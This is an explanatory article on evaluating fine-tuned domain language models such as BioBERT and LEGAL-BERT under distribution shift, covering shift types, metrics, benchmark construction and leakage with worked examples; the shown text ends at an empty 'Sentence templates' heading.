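# Out-of-distribution evaluation of fine-tuned domain language models: why in-distribution gains can reverse on shifted data

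## What domain language models are and what their test scores measure

A domain language model, or domain model, is a language model trained only on text from one field, such as medicine or law, or trained on text from that field in addition to general text. A general model is trained on broad text such as encyclopaedias, books and web pages. Researchers and institutions use both kinds to sort and mark up documents, for example to find the diagnoses in a discharge letter or the convention articles that a court case concerns. They usually choose between models by comparing scores on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples from the same dataset as the task's training examples. Domain models often score higher on this test set, but in some studies they score lower than the general model on text from another hospital, year or website. Out-of-distribution evaluation tests for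 such reversals using data whose source or production process differs in a stated way from that of the task's training data.

Most of these models are BERT-family encoders, which are smaller than current chat systems, but research groups still build them. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) released a set of German medical encoders and argued for small models where computing power is limited, privacy rules are strict and processing has to stay local.

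### How a BERT-type encoder works

An encoder turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a simple classifier can use. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the design that the later models follow with variations.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) describe how an algorithm builds such a vocabulary in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins two existing pieces into a new one, choosing joins that occur often in a corpus, until the vocabulary reaches the set size. (WordPiece, the variant BERT uses, chooses joins by likelihood instead of raw frequency.) Words common in that corpus therefore stay whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. BERT's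 vocabulary, which comes from Wikipedia and books, has an entry for "diabetes" but splits the overdose treatment naloxone into na, lo, xon and e.

Pretraining needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. A mask marker replaces 80% of the picked tokens, a random token replaces another 10%, and the remaining 10% stay as they are. The marker never occurs in later use, so training on masked tokens alone would prepare the model poorly for ordinary text. BERT was pretrained this way on about 3.3 billion words, and its parameters (110 million in the base size) capture a good deal about grammar and about which words go together.

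Fine-tuning is training on labelled examples of the task. Every input begins with a special marker, and the encoder's final vector for that marker, c, stands for the whole text. The engineer adds one weight vector w_k for each label k, and the model computes

P(k | text) = exp(w_k · c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · c)

so that the label whose weights align best with c gets the highest probability. These weights are the only new parameters. For a yes-or-no task on the base model, where c has 768 entries, there are 1,536 of them. Fine-tuning nevertheless adjusts all 110 million parameters, which Devlin and colleagues could do in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a Google machine-learning processor. A fine-tuned model thus depends on two bodies of text: the pretraining corpus, which set the starting values, and the labelled dataset, which moved them.

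### Ways to build a domain model

General pretraining text contains little of the vocabulary of specialised fields. Bhatt, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Universality of Deep Contextual Language Models*, give this as a reason to check general models before relying on them for medical, legal or financial documents. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, compared the options for applying BERT to legal text. They collected about 12 GB of English legal text. Over 60% of it was US contracts and court cases, and the rest was EU and UK legislation and cases from the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. The simplest option, which served as the baseline, was to fine-tune BERT without any legal pretraining.

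Continued pretraining starts with BERT's weights and vocabulary and continues training the model to predict hidden words, now in the field's text. This is meant to add the field's usage to what the model already captures about English, with modest computation. Devlin and colleagues had suggested up to 100,000 additional steps. Chalkidis and colleagues used up to 500,000, expecting the longer training to help because BERT's much longer training on generic text had skewed it towards generic language. *BioBERT* (2019), which describes an early biomedical model of this kind, keeps BERT's vocabulary so that the new model remains interchangeable with BERT, and because the existing word pieces can still spell any new word.

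Pretraining from scratch starts with random weights and a new vocabulary built from the field's text. The legal version used BERT's architecture and vocabulary size and trained for one million steps. Pretraining this way is expected to keep technical terms whole and avoid having to undo a generic starting point. The vocabulary of *SciBERT* (2019), built from scientific papers, shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with an ill-fitting vocabulary uses capacity on word fragments, and that further training may never fully undo a poor initialisation. Their biomedical vocabulary shortened the average input in a drug-interaction dataset from 106 tokens to 76.

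On a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets, a model pretrained from scratch on abstracts from PubMed, the biomedical literature database, averaged 81.2, compared with 80.0 for a model whose pretraining continued from BERT and kept BERT's vocabulary. This is weaker support for pretraining from scratch than it appears, because a single question-answering dataset with 140 test questions supplies about 0.9 of the 1.2-point difference under the benchmark's averaging rule.

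A model can also be pretrained on the task's own documents, without their labels. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls this task-adaptive pretraining. A labelled dataset tends to cover a narrow slice of its field, so a small corpus that matches the slice may give much of the benefit of a huge one that covers the field. In one of the paper's low-data tests, the task corpus was 80 kilobytes and the biomedical corpus was 47 gigabytes. The test started from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on far more text, and measured F1 (explained below) on classifying relations between chemicals and proteins. RoBERTa alone scored 81.9. Further pretraining on task text raised this to 82.6, on biomedical papers to 84.2, and on papers followed by task text to 84.4.

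In law, the gains over BERT on held-out test sets were modest. Chalkidis and colleagues report gains of about 0.2 points for assigning subject labels to EU laws, 0.8 for predicting whether the human rights court found a violation, 2.5 for predicting which articles the state had violated, and between 1.1 and 1.8 for extracting elements of US contracts. They tuned BERT over a wider range of learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths than was customary, which makes these gains more believable. Neither continued pretraining nor pretraining from scratch was best on every task.

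He and colleagues came to a similar view six years later, after trying three strategies on one 13.5 GB German medical corpus. A new vocabulary helped most in marking entities such as drugs and diagnoses, while pretraining from scratch with the general vocabulary did well in classification. On one classification task, the model given continued pretraining scored below the general model it started from. Another general model scored highest on that task, but its pretraining corpus had contained the task's data, so its score may partly reflect prior exposure.

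### Two mismatches that look alike

The three datasets used to fine-tune and test LEGAL-BERT come from public repositories that also supplied its pretraining text. The test documents therefore closely match both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning documents. People who download such a model will often have neither match, and the two are easy to confuse. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of generalisation tests, distinguishes them by treating pretraining, training and test data as separate distributions.

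Pretraining mismatch is a difference between the pretraining text and the task. Gururangan and colleagues created it deliberately by giving RoBERTa extra pretraining on product reviews, which lowered its score on the chemical–protein task from 81.9 to 79.4. Pretraining on an irrelevant field usually hurt performance, though two computer-science tasks improved slightly. Text from the right field can also be a poor match. Pretraining on the documents of a different biomedical dataset lowered the score on the same task to 80.4. Gu and colleagues saw something similar with a model pretrained on biomedical papers and then on hospital notes. It averaged 77.3 on their benchmark of biomedical-literature tasks, close to BERT's 76.1 and well below the 80.3 of BioBERT, which was pretrained on the papers but not the notes.

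Deployment mismatch is a difference between the fine-tuning data and the data on which people later use the model. A classifier fine-tuned on cases from the human rights court and then applied to complaints before a national court has this problem regardless of how it was pretrained. The experiments in the previous paragraph did not test for it, because each used a single dataset for both fine-tuning and testing. Reversals between domain and general models on shifted data occur under deployment mismatch.

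A domain model can do worse than a general one when its pretraining data doesn't match the data it is used on. Suppose a hospital takes a model pretrained on discharge letters, fine-tunes it on its own letters, and then runs it on messages from patients. The messages would differ from the fine-tuning data whichever model the hospital used, but they would resemble some of the web text in a general model's pretraining corpus, while being unlike anything the domain model was trained on. Bhatt and colleagues list field, medium of expression, population and time period as separate dimensions on which language varies, and calling a model "medical" specifies only its field.

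A held-out test set cannot show any of this. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a random split of one dataset is enough for in-distribution testing. To build a shifted test set (a labelled out-of-distribution set for the same task), the evaluator must decide what should differ, then find or make data that differ in that way.

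### Covariate, label and concept shift

In the notation of Yu and colleagues, a distribution shift is present when P_tr(X, Y) ≠ P_te(X, Y), where X is the text, Y is its correct label, and "tr" and "te" mark the training and test data. The joint probability can be factored as P(X) · P(Y | X) or as P(Y) · P(X | Y), and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays | Example |
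|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | A second hospital abbreviates heavily, but a clinician would label each note by the same rule as before. |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | A court finds violations in a third of its cases where it used to find them in two thirds, and cases of each outcome read as they always did. |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | often P(X) | A higher court overrules a precedent, and facts that used to count as a violation no longer do. |

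Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, define covariate and label shift only by what changes. What stays the same is also useful to record when auditing a model, because it determines what a bad score means. Under covariate shift, the old annotation guidelines remain valid, so annotators can apply them to the new texts. Under concept shift, the old guidelines give wrong answers, so a model that followed them perfectly would still score badly. Real shifts tend to mix these kinds. For example, a new hospital probably has both a different house style and different patients.

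### What the scores count

Label shift also affects the scores themselves. In an invented example, a model has to find the 200 notes that report a bad reaction to a drug among 1,000 notes from a clinic.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction reported (200 notes) | 160 | 40 |
| No reaction reported (800 notes) | 80 | 720 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (160 + 720) / 1,000 = 0.880. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, 160 / 240 = 0.667, and recall is the share of true reactions that it finds, 160 / 200 = 0.800. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.727 here. The same calculation for the class "no reaction" gives 0.923. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here 0.825. Because every class has equal weight, a low F1 on a rare class lowers macro-F1 as much as a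 low F1 on a common one. A model that always answered no would have an accuracy of 0.800 on these notes but a macro-F1 of 0.444.

At a second clinic, only 50 notes in 1,000 report a reaction. If the model still finds 80% of the reactions and still wrongly flags 10% of the other notes, it gives 40 correct yes answers and 95 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 0.895, while precision falls to 0.296 and macro-F1 falls to 0.687, even though the model handles each type of note as well as it did before.

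### Four scores, two models

Let this be the domain model, and put beside it a general model that finds only 60% of the reactions but wrongly flags just 4% of the other notes. Their macro-F1 scores on the two clinics are these:

| | Held-out test set | Shifted test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 0.825 | 0.687 | 0.138 |
| General model | 0.807 | 0.739 | 0.068 |
| Gap (domain minus general) | +0.018 | −0.052 | |

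The gap is positive on the held-out set and negative on the shifted one, which is what "reversal" means. Gap and drop are connected by simple subtraction:

shifted gap = held-out gap − (domain model's drop − general model's drop)

A domain model that leads on held-out data therefore falls behind on shifted data only if its score drops more than the general model's does, by a margin larger than that lead. Here the domain model's score drops 0.070 more than the general model's, which exceeds its lead of 0.018.

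Showing a reversal requires all four scores. The domain model's two scores show that it dropped by 0.138, but not which model to choose. If the general model had scored 0.650 at the second clinic, the domain model would have had the same drop and a wider lead than before. The two scores on the shifted data show the general model ahead, but it might also have been ahead on the held-out data, in which case nothing reversed. Even with all four scores, a lead as small as 0.018 could come from chance in a single training run, so the evaluator needs repeated runs and a statistical test before treating the change of sign as real. The table also doesn't show what caused the reversal, though in this example only the frequency of reactions changed.

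## Building shifted test sets from other times, places and sources

To build a shifted test set, an evaluator first writes down how the deployment data will differ from the fine-tuning data, before looking for texts. The remaining steps are to choose whether to separate old from new data by time, place or source, collect or split the texts, align the labels, remove duplicates and leaks, measure how much the new set differs from the old, and hold out part of it for the final test. An evaluator who starts with the dataset that is easiest to download will often find a drop in performance, but won't know in which deployment to expect it.

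The written statement can be short if it is specific. A clinic might write that the model will read referral letters written after January by nurses as well as doctors, at three practices that supplied no training data. This names changes in period, author and institution. The statement should also list what will stay the same, such as the language and the definition of the label, because a test set that changes them would measure a problem the clinic won't have. If several things will change together, a test set that combines those changes best forecasts the model's performance, and sets that change one thing at a time help explain it.

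### Five axes for the split

| Axis | How to make the split | What a lower score can reveal | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Train on documents from before a cut-off date, test on later ones | Reliance on the names and topics of one period | Class frequencies, law, document templates |
| Institution | Hold out every document from one hospital, court or company | Reliance on house style and local abbreviations | Mix of patients or cases, coding rules |
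| Platform | Train on one website or document type, test on another | Reliance on one format or tone | Length, topics, annotators |
| Population | Hold out texts by or about one group of people | Uneven performance between groups | Topics, class frequencies, sample size |
| Annotation source | Have a second team label the texts | Reliance on one team's labelling habits | The definition of the label |

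Splitting by date is easy and matches how institutions use models, which they fit to past documents and run on future ones. The results are hard to interpret, though, because a court's later cases can differ in topic, share of violations and applicable law all at once. Dividing the later material into successive periods, as researchers have done with Ukrainian court decisions, helps a little. A sudden fall in scores when a statute takes effect suggests a change in the law, while a slow decline suggests drifting topics or vocabulary. Later documents can also have less reliable labels. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed peer reviews that people had certainly written, so they used none from after 2022, when reviewers may have had help from a chatbot.

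When data come from several hospitals, the evaluator can hold out each one in turn to see whether a single unusual hospital caused a drop in performance. Researchers have tested clinical models across hospitals this way. A patient treated at two hospitals should appear on only one side of the train-test split.

Text from different platforms can differ in length as well as tone. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five language tasks. In its toxicity task, a model fine-tuned on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, is tested on tweets, among other texts. The comments are on average three times as long as the tweets, so poor results on the tweets could be due to their length rather than to other features of Twitter.

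Population splits require information about authors or patients that many datasets lack, and small groups give imprecise scores. Splits by annotator best isolate the effect of labelling when a second team relabels the same texts.

On most of these axes, it is useful to score the models on both the full set of new texts and a subset that matches the old test set in length and class frequencies. If scores drop on the full set but not on the subset, differences in length or class frequencies probably explain the drop.

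### Leaving out one domain or changing the benchmark

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell machine-written text from human text, and tested it under two kinds of shift. The first test used MAGE, a benchmark with ten domains and 27 text generators. They trained on nine domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every domain. The labels and the pool of generators stay fixed, so mainly the writing domain changes. In the second test, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, which can change the domain, generators, prompts and labelling rules together.

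The table gives two measures for detectors trained on MAGE. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. The last column is the share of machine texts that the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Test data | AUROC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, held-out test set | 0.982 | 0.801 |
| MAGE, one domain left out (average of ten) | 0.934 | 0.588 |
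| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.931 | 0.529 |
| MIRAGE (five mixed domains) | 0.787 | 0.242 |
| FAID (academic texts) | 0.718 | 0.038 |
| HC3 (answers by people and by ChatGPT) | 0.988 | 0.896 |

A test set from another source can be out-of-distribution and still easy. Changing the benchmark usually lowers performance more than leaving out a domain, but the detector did better on HC3 than on its own held-out test set, even though Shen and colleagues describe transfer to HC3 as the harder setting. HC3 has only one generator, ChatGPT, whose output may be easy to detect.

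The single-domain results need similar caution. With one domain left out of training, the share caught ranged from 0.274 on news summaries to 0.866 on posts from a debating forum, and the forum figure is higher than the held-out score for MAGE as a whole. Domains differ in difficulty even without a shift, so to isolate the effect of leaving out news summaries, the evaluator would need to score the same summaries with a detector that had seen that domain in training. Each of these shift experiments also used a single seed, so small differences between domains may be due to chance.

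Leaving out one domain is the better design for explaining a failure, because fewer things change. For forecasting, the evaluator should pick the design closer to what the written statement describes. For example, a school that buys a detector trained on public data and runs it on its own pupils' essays faces something closer to a change of benchmark than to the omission of one domain.

### Aligning the labels

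Two datasets can use the same word for different things. HSOL, a collection of tweets that Yuan and colleagues considered for BOSS, has three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hateful, and neither. They needed two classes and counted the first two as toxic. This is reasonable for a toxicity model but not for a model fine-tuned to find only hate speech. In this invented example, two such models read 1,000 new tweets:

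| Type of tweet | Number | Flagged by domain model | Flagged by general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Offensive, not hateful | 300 | 45 | 120 |
| Neither | 600 | 15 | 20 |

If offensive tweets count as positive, the domain model finds 125 of 400 and raises 15 false alarms, for a positive-class F1 of 0.463. If only hateful tweets count, it finds 80 of 100 and raises 60 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.667. Suppose the two models scored 0.780 and 0.740 on the held-out test set, where only hateful tweets were positive.

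| F1 for the positive class | Domain model | General model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 0.780 | 0.740 | +0.040 |
| New tweets, only hateful ones positive | 0.667 | 0.481 | +0.186 |
| New tweets, hateful and offensive ones positive | 0.463 | 0.636 | −0.173 |

The domain model's score drops by 0.317 under the new labels but by only 0.113 under the original definition, so the change of definition accounts for nearly two thirds of the drop. It also accounts entirely for the reversal, because the general model wins only by flagging more of the tweets that the definition used to label its training data excludes. If the moderators who will use the model want offensive tweets flagged, the last row is the relevant one, but both models should then be fine-tuned on the new definition before they are compared.

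Published test sets may have the same problem. The Implicit Hate dataset in BOSS has a "not hate" class, which Yuan and colleagues treated as benign. An insult aimed at no particular group could therefore count as toxic in Civil Comments but benign in Implicit Hate, which may account for some of the 23-point drop between the two datasets.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added 15 out-of-distribution test sets to GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks. For the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it converted fill-in questions from a high-school English exam and labeled every sentence with a wrong answer as unacceptable. One example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't", where the reply doesn't fit the question. A wrong answer can also leave a sentence grammatical but senseless, and fine-tuning on grammar alone doesn't train a model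 to reject such sentences.

A label-coding error can look like an extreme distribution shift. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) reports that BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labeled positive or negative, scores 0.21 on longer film reviews from IMDb and 0.16 on Yelp reviews. Guessing would score about 0.5. When Yang and colleagues tested the same transfer, a BERT of the same size averaged 89% over four review sets, including these two. The low scores would make sense if the training and test sets coded positive and negative in opposite ways. When a score is far below chance, evaluators should check the label files before drawing conclusions about robustness.

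The most direct way to check whether a label's definition has changed is to have people apply the old definition to the new texts. Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few examples from the original datasets, then had them label 1,000 texts from each new dataset. The human average fell from 87.1 on the original tasks to 80.1 on the new ones, while the best model's average fell from 89.2 to 74.6. The human decline suggests that some of the models' drop comes from changed definitions or harder texts, though the human figures for three of the eight tasks were still provisional.

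### Removing duplicates and leaks

A leak exposes a model to test material during training, which makes the shift look milder than it is. The most common leak occurs when related documents are divided between the training and test sets, such as two letters about one patient, or an appeal and the lower court ruling whose account of the facts it repeats. The evaluator should therefore split the data by patient, case or author rather than by document. Shen and colleagues split their peer reviews by the paper under review, which kept all reviews of a paper in the same set.

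Copied passages need a separate search. Yuan and colleagues found that one candidate dataset, DocNLI, contained examples from another, and filtered them out. When Shen and colleagues pooled several benchmarks for training, they removed every training example that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test example. An automatic rule like this can remove too much in law or medicine, where unrelated documents quote the same statute or use the same form. In those fields, it is safer to read a sample of the matches first and ignore the standard wording.

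Leaks into pretraining are harder to find, and they matter more when the evaluator compares two models, because the test texts may be in only one model's pretraining data. LEGAL-BERT's pretraining text came from the same repositories as its test cases. The evaluator should check any available documentation of both models' pretraining corpora and prefer test documents dated after both models were released. Yuan and colleagues similarly regarded a later date as the only confirmed shift for large language models.

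### Measuring how far the new set lies from the old

A distance measure helps the evaluator describe a shift and notice a "new" set that is nearly a copy of the old one. The simplest is the share of words that two datasets have in common. Yang and colleagues also report the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares vectors from a language model:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

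Here x and x′ are different texts from the old set, y and y′ are different texts from the new one, and k is a function that gives similar vectors a high value. The result is near zero if texts are no more similar to others in their own set than to texts in the other set.

Vector-based measures seem to capture subject matter better than word counts do. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) tested whether various measures could sort questions into their known subjects. Measures based on shared words and phrases failed, while the stronger vector-based ones came close to the paper's own measure, which did best.

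However, a distance measure that recognises a text's subject may not predict how much performance will drop. In GLUE-X, the distances from SST-2 to the IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews are between 2.2 and 2.4, among the largest in the benchmark, yet the best model's score fell only from 97.3 to 94.7 on the sentiment test sets. The exam sentences are only 0.23 away from the original grammar data and share many words with it, but on these sentences the same model's correlation with the correct labels fell from 74.3 to 37.9. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor grammar result to an especially large difference from the training data, but their own distances do not support this.

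Kayal, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Too Far?*, measured something else, namely how unfamiliar a text is to a pretrained model. They used a cloze test, an exercise in filling in missing words. A program finds the nouns in a text and hides them, and BERT offers its five best guesses for each one. The score is

domain gap = 1 − (nouns among the five guesses / nouns hidden)

If BERT recovers one noun out of five, the "domain gap" score is 0.8. This score describes one model on one text, and is unrelated to the gap between two models' scores. Kayal and colleagues scored 13 million product descriptions from Amazon, sorted them into four bands and drew 500,000 from each. They fine-tuned BERT to predict a product's category, using half of each band for training and half for testing.

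| F1 after fine-tuning on all the training data | Tested on most familiar band | Tested on least familiar band |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on most familiar band | 0.807 | 0.649 |
| Fine-tuned on least familiar band | 0.731 | 0.742 |

The model fine-tuned on familiar text lost 20% of its score on unfamiliar text, while the model fine-tuned on unfamiliar text lost only 1.5% on familiar text. A symmetric measure such as MMD could not have predicted this difference, because it gives the same number in both directions. Kayal and colleagues recommend diverse fine-tuning data because of the small drops. But the model with the small drop also scored lower on familiar text, so a buyer who expects mostly familiar text should prefer the model fine-tuned on it.

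They also continued BERT's pretraining on the three less familiar bands and fine-tuned the resulting model on the most familiar one. This domain model beat plain BERT by 0.005 on the most familiar band and by 0.010 on the least familiar, so its gain did not reverse. The lead on the least familiar band may be slightly inflated, because the extra pretraining text came partly from that band and may have included descriptions of the test products.

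An evaluator choosing between a domain model and a general one can run the cloze test with both and compare how well they predict the missing words in the new texts. The two scores are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. BERT fills each blank with a single token, so a noun that its vocabulary splits into pieces always counts as a miss, while a model with its own medical vocabulary could get the same noun right.

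### Choosing among candidate sets in BOSS and GLUE-X

To build BOSS, Yuan and colleagues picked one large and varied dataset for fine-tuning on each task. They then looked for three test sets that came from different sources than the training set and one another, had low semantic similarity to the training set, and caused a clear drop in a baseline model's performance. They measured similarity with SimCSE, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. The baseline for toxicity was T5, a general model, which had an accuracy of 87.15% on held-out data from Civil Comments.

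| Candidate | Source | Similarity to Civil Comments | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil | Altered Civil Comments | 95.17 | 57.47 | Kept |
| AbuseAnalyzer | Gab, a social network | 79.60 | 74.41 | Rejected, too similar |
| OLID | Twitter | 76.20 | 85.00 | Rejected, too similar |
| Implicit Hate | Twitter | 69.05 | 63.77 | Kept |
| Hate Speech | Stormfront, a web forum | 66.89 | 80.43 | Rejected, drop too small |
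| ToxiGen | Machine-written | 62.09 | 68.83 | Kept |
| HSOL | Twitter | 50.96 | 75.98 | Rejected, same source as Implicit Hate |

The selection rules are looser for adversarial sets, which people write or alter to make models fail. Yuan and colleagues kept AdvCivil, even though it was the most similar candidate, because they had made it by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. Such sets are closer to challenge tests than to natural shifts. Similarity is again a poor predictor of difficulty, since the least similar candidate, HSOL, caused a smaller drop than either ToxiGen or Implicit Hate.

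The rule about drops makes for a demanding benchmark, but it can bias a comparison if the baseline is one of the models compared. A model can score badly on a set because the set is hard for every model, or because of a weakness of its own. Choosing by its drop selects for both. General difficulty affects both models and largely cancels out of the gap, while the particular weakness remains. In this invented example, two models are equally good over four candidate sets:

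| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | 78 | 76 | 68 | 70 | 73 |
| General model | 70 | 68 | 76 | 78 | 73 |

The domain model trails the general model by 8 points if an evaluator keeps only the two sets on which the domain model does worst (sets 3 and 4), but leads by 8 points if the evaluator keeps only the two on which the general model does worst.

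This objection weakens one of the main findings from BOSS and strengthens another. Yuan and colleagues report that large language models beat small fine-tuned ones on most of the shifted sets. (The small models, which they call "domain-specific", are general models fine-tuned on one dataset, not domain models in the sense used here.) Of the 15 sets, gpt-3.5-turbo without examples won on 8 and text-davinci-003 on 9. Such a narrow majority is weak evidence, because the sets were chosen partly because the small baseline did badly on them. Yuan and colleagues also found that five methods for improving robustness gave no consistent gain over ordinary fine-tuning. That result is more believable, because the choice of sets was biased against ordinary fine-tuning.

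The rule can also exclude the results most useful to someone buying a domain model. BioNLI, a test of reasoning about biomedical abstracts, had almost no similarity to the training set for its task, but Yuan and colleagues rejected it because T5 still scored 77.6%. A hospital deciding whether it needs a biomedical model would benefit from knowing that a general model can handle biomedical text.

GLUE-X avoids this bias because Yang and colleagues chose popular datasets whose labels matched the original tasks and measured distances only afterwards. Yuan and colleagues criticise that approach as unsystematic, and it does include some very mild shifts. One GLUE-X test set is a second portion of the dataset used for training, at a distance of only 0.037, which Yuan and colleagues left out of BOSS as too similar. When comparing two models, it is safest to combine the approaches by choosing test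 sets by source, labels and distance, fixing the list before running either model, and reporting results on every set. An evaluator who wants only hard sets can select them with a third model, preferably one unrelated to both candidates.

Later work has not replaced either benchmark with a settled standard. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still presents BOSS as a notable out-of-distribution suite. Researchers have turned their attention to chat models, whose training data are often secret, and *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states that it assumes its test sets are out-of-distribution. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes 9,592 sentences that other researchers made by restyling SST-2, for instance by changing "do" to "doth". Restyling lets evaluators know and control the shift, but few institutions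 will receive such text. The older approach still works for fine-tuned encoders, because the evaluator knows the fine-tuning data and can say how the test data differ from them.

### Keeping part of the set for the final test

Once a shifted test set exists, people start to use it to choose settings, which makes its scores too optimistic. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing each model's settings and saved version using the original task's data before testing it on the new sets. An evaluator who needs shifted data for development should divide the set by patient, case or author before seeing any scores, and keep one part unopened for the final test until the models and settings are fixed.

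In their study of AI-text detection, Shen and colleagues tried several ways of combining two detectors on the ten left-out MAGE domains and reported the one that did best there. It raised the share of machine texts caught from 0.588 to 0.690. On HC3, which they had not used to choose the combination, it raised the share from 0.896 to 0.921. The gain on HC3 was smaller partly because that set is easier and left less room for improvement, but the gain on the ten domains may also reflect luck, since the combination was chosen for its results on them.

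## Building tests for one suspected weakness

A constructed test changes one thing about the text at a time, unlike test sets from other times, places or sources, which usually change several at once. The evaluator starts with a suspected weakness, for example that a model recognises only the drug names in its fine-tuning data, and prepares examples that a model with this weakness would get wrong. To do this, the evaluator can sort existing test items by whether their terms are new, write sentence templates, edit real texts so that the correct label changes, or add typing errors and other changes that should not affect the answer.

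### Terms seen and unseen in training

A model for named entity recognition marks the names of things such as diseases or drugs. Test sets for this task repeat many names from the fine-tuning data, so a model can earn much of its score by memorising them. To measure the rest, the evaluator lists every name in the fine-tuning data along with its concept (its entry in a medical database), and sorts the names in the test set into three groups:

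- **Memorised:** the fine-tuning data contain the same name.
- **New synonym:** the data contain the concept, but only under other names.
- **New concept:** the data contain neither.

The test uses recall within each group rather than precision, because false alarms do not belong to any group. It has no fixed pass mark, but much lower recall on new names than on memorised ones indicates the weakness. Comparing two models' recall in each group also helps in choosing between them.

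Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, fine-tuned BERT, BioBERT and two other biomedical models on two collections. NCBI-disease has disease names from 793 PubMed articles. BC5CDR has disease names and chemical names, which they treated as separate datasets. They averaged the scores over five runs.

| Test mentions | Number | BERT recall | BioBERT recall | Gap |
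|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease, memorised | 515 | 95.0 | 95.5 | +0.5 |
| NCBI-disease, new synonyms | 191 | 79.0 | 80.9 | +1.9 |
| NCBI-disease, new concepts | 81 | 70.7 | 84.1 | +13.4 |
| BC5CDR diseases, memorised | 2,642 | 91.5 | 93.3 | +1.8 |
| BC5CDR diseases, new synonyms | 960 | 64.0 | 74.9 | +10.9 |
| BC5CDR diseases, new concepts | 642 | 63.4 | 73.7 | +10.3 |
| BC5CDR chemicals, memorised | 3,438 | 97.0 | 97.8 | +0.8 |
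| BC5CDR chemicals, new synonyms | 456 | 72.4 | 82.1 | +9.7 |
| BC5CDR chemicals, new concepts | 1,453 | 81.1 | 87.0 | +5.9 |

In all three datasets, domain pretraining helps more on new names than on memorised ones. New names make up 38% of the disease mentions in BC5CDR but account for nearly four fifths of the additional mentions that BioBERT finds. Finding memorised names hardly requires a language model, since a program that only looked up names from the fine-tuning data found 96.7% of the memorised BC5CDR diseases, more than either BERT or BioBERT.

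The largest difference is on abbreviations among the new concepts in NCBI-disease, where BioBERT's recall is 89.6 and BERT's is 65.2, a lead of 24.4 points. This group has only about 26 mentions, so the lead amounts to roughly six abbreviations. BioBERT also leads by 16.8 points on BC5CDR, which has about 46 such abbreviations, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

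The names counted as new here are absent from the fine-tuning data, but BioBERT's pretraining text may have included them. That text came from PubMed, as did both test collections, so it may even have included the test articles. Kim and Kang also tested "COVID-19", which could not have been in the pretraining text because BioBERT dates from 2019. They collected 5,000 PubMed sentences containing the term and counted a mention as found if the model marked a span that included it. After fine-tuning on NCBI-disease, BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions and BERT found 18.7%, so BioBERT kept its lead on a name that was absent from its pretraining text.

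BlueBERT, a model pretrained on PubMed text and hospital notes, had recall 1.9 points above BERT's on the NCBI-disease test set but 4.9 points below it on COVID-19 (13.8% against 18.7%). This meets the definition of a reversal, though on a single term, and BlueBERT still led BERT by 6 points on the other new concepts. The version tested was also larger than BERT and ignored capital letters, so its pretraining text may not be the reason for the reversal.

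Kim and Kang found why BioBERT missed so many mentions by making further changes to the data. Replacing "COVID-19" with "COVID" in the same sentences raised its recall from 45.7% to 85.8%. Instead changing one disease name in the fine-tuning data from "EA-2" to "EA" lowered recall on COVID-19 to 11.2%. Recognition depended heavily on whether the fine-tuning data contained a disease name with a hyphen and a number. A hospital can expect the model to tend to miss diseases with unusually shaped names, but would have to count such names in its own documents to know how many it would miss.

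Improving a model's ability to recognise new concepts can lower its held-out score. Kim and Kang tried a training method that gives less weight to words whose label is almost always the same. It raised BioBERT's recall on new concepts in NCBI-disease from 84.1 to 86.1 but lowered its overall F1 from 88.6 to 87.5, so anyone choosing by overall F1 would have rejected the version that was better at recognising new diseases.

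### Sentence templates

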